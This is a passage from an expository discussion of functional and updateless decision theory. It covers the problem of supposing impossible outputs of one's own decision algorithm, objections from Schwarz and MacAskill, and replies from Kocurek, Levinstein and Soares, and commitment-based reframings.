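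The claim that agents face only a limited class of questions is more plausible. But in Troll Bridge, the agent faces a question of this kind, how the troll would respond if the agent crossed, and both proof search and conditional probability give bad answers to it.

Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, has two further worries about the supposition. An agent that makes it is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false, so the agent's beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear what else stays fixed when the agent supposes that the function gives a different answer in this problem. If the function's answer in another problem changes too, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

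An agent considering an action could suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes it. This could be true, because agents of that kind are possible, whereas the function the agent actually uses cannot return a different output. Kocurek develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), although he is a causal decision theorist. "My decision algorithm" can mean the function the agent actually uses, or whatever function it would be using in the situation it imagines. If D is an output the agent's function does not return, "my decision algorithm returns D" is false but possible on the second reading, and Kocurek thinks this reading still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent needs the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it uses and stays certain of this whatever output it supposes.

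The problem hardly arises for most people, because they do not know their own decision algorithm, but A() can read its source code. Kocurek concedes that such artificial agents may need impossible suppositions. Taylor's second proposal avoids these suppositions by dropping the other half of his condition, so an agent that knows its code still supposes that the code would have been different.

Kocurek answers the worry about probability with the idea he developed with Jerzak that supposing something impossible changes what words mean. Even if an agent uses "not" in a nonstandard sense, a theorist who describes the agent using the standard "not" can assign probabilities that obey all the usual laws. This removes the formal objection, but the agent must still choose an interpretation.

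Schwarz also rejects the theory's verdicts. If a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless they pay $1, the theory tells them not to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about others. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values both payoffs equally, cooperating is better whatever the other does, since it gives a total of 4 instead of 3 when the other cooperates and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects. The agents can work this out without supposing anything impossible. But this changes what the agents want, and UDT was meant to produce cooperation between agents that care only about their own payoffs.

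Kocurek reports that MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, agrees with Schwarz that the lack of an account of impossible suppositions is a major problem for functional decision theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* but grant that it needs a more developed account of these suppositions. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a later defense, accepts that the theory may be poorly defined and tries to build well-defined variants that serve the same purpose.

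*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as stuck on opposing intuitions and treats the theory as one about commitment. A commitment made before a prediction can cause the prediction, so causal reasoning is enough to show that committing is worthwhile. This argument does not help in Nesov's mugging, where the agent learns of the game too late to commit.
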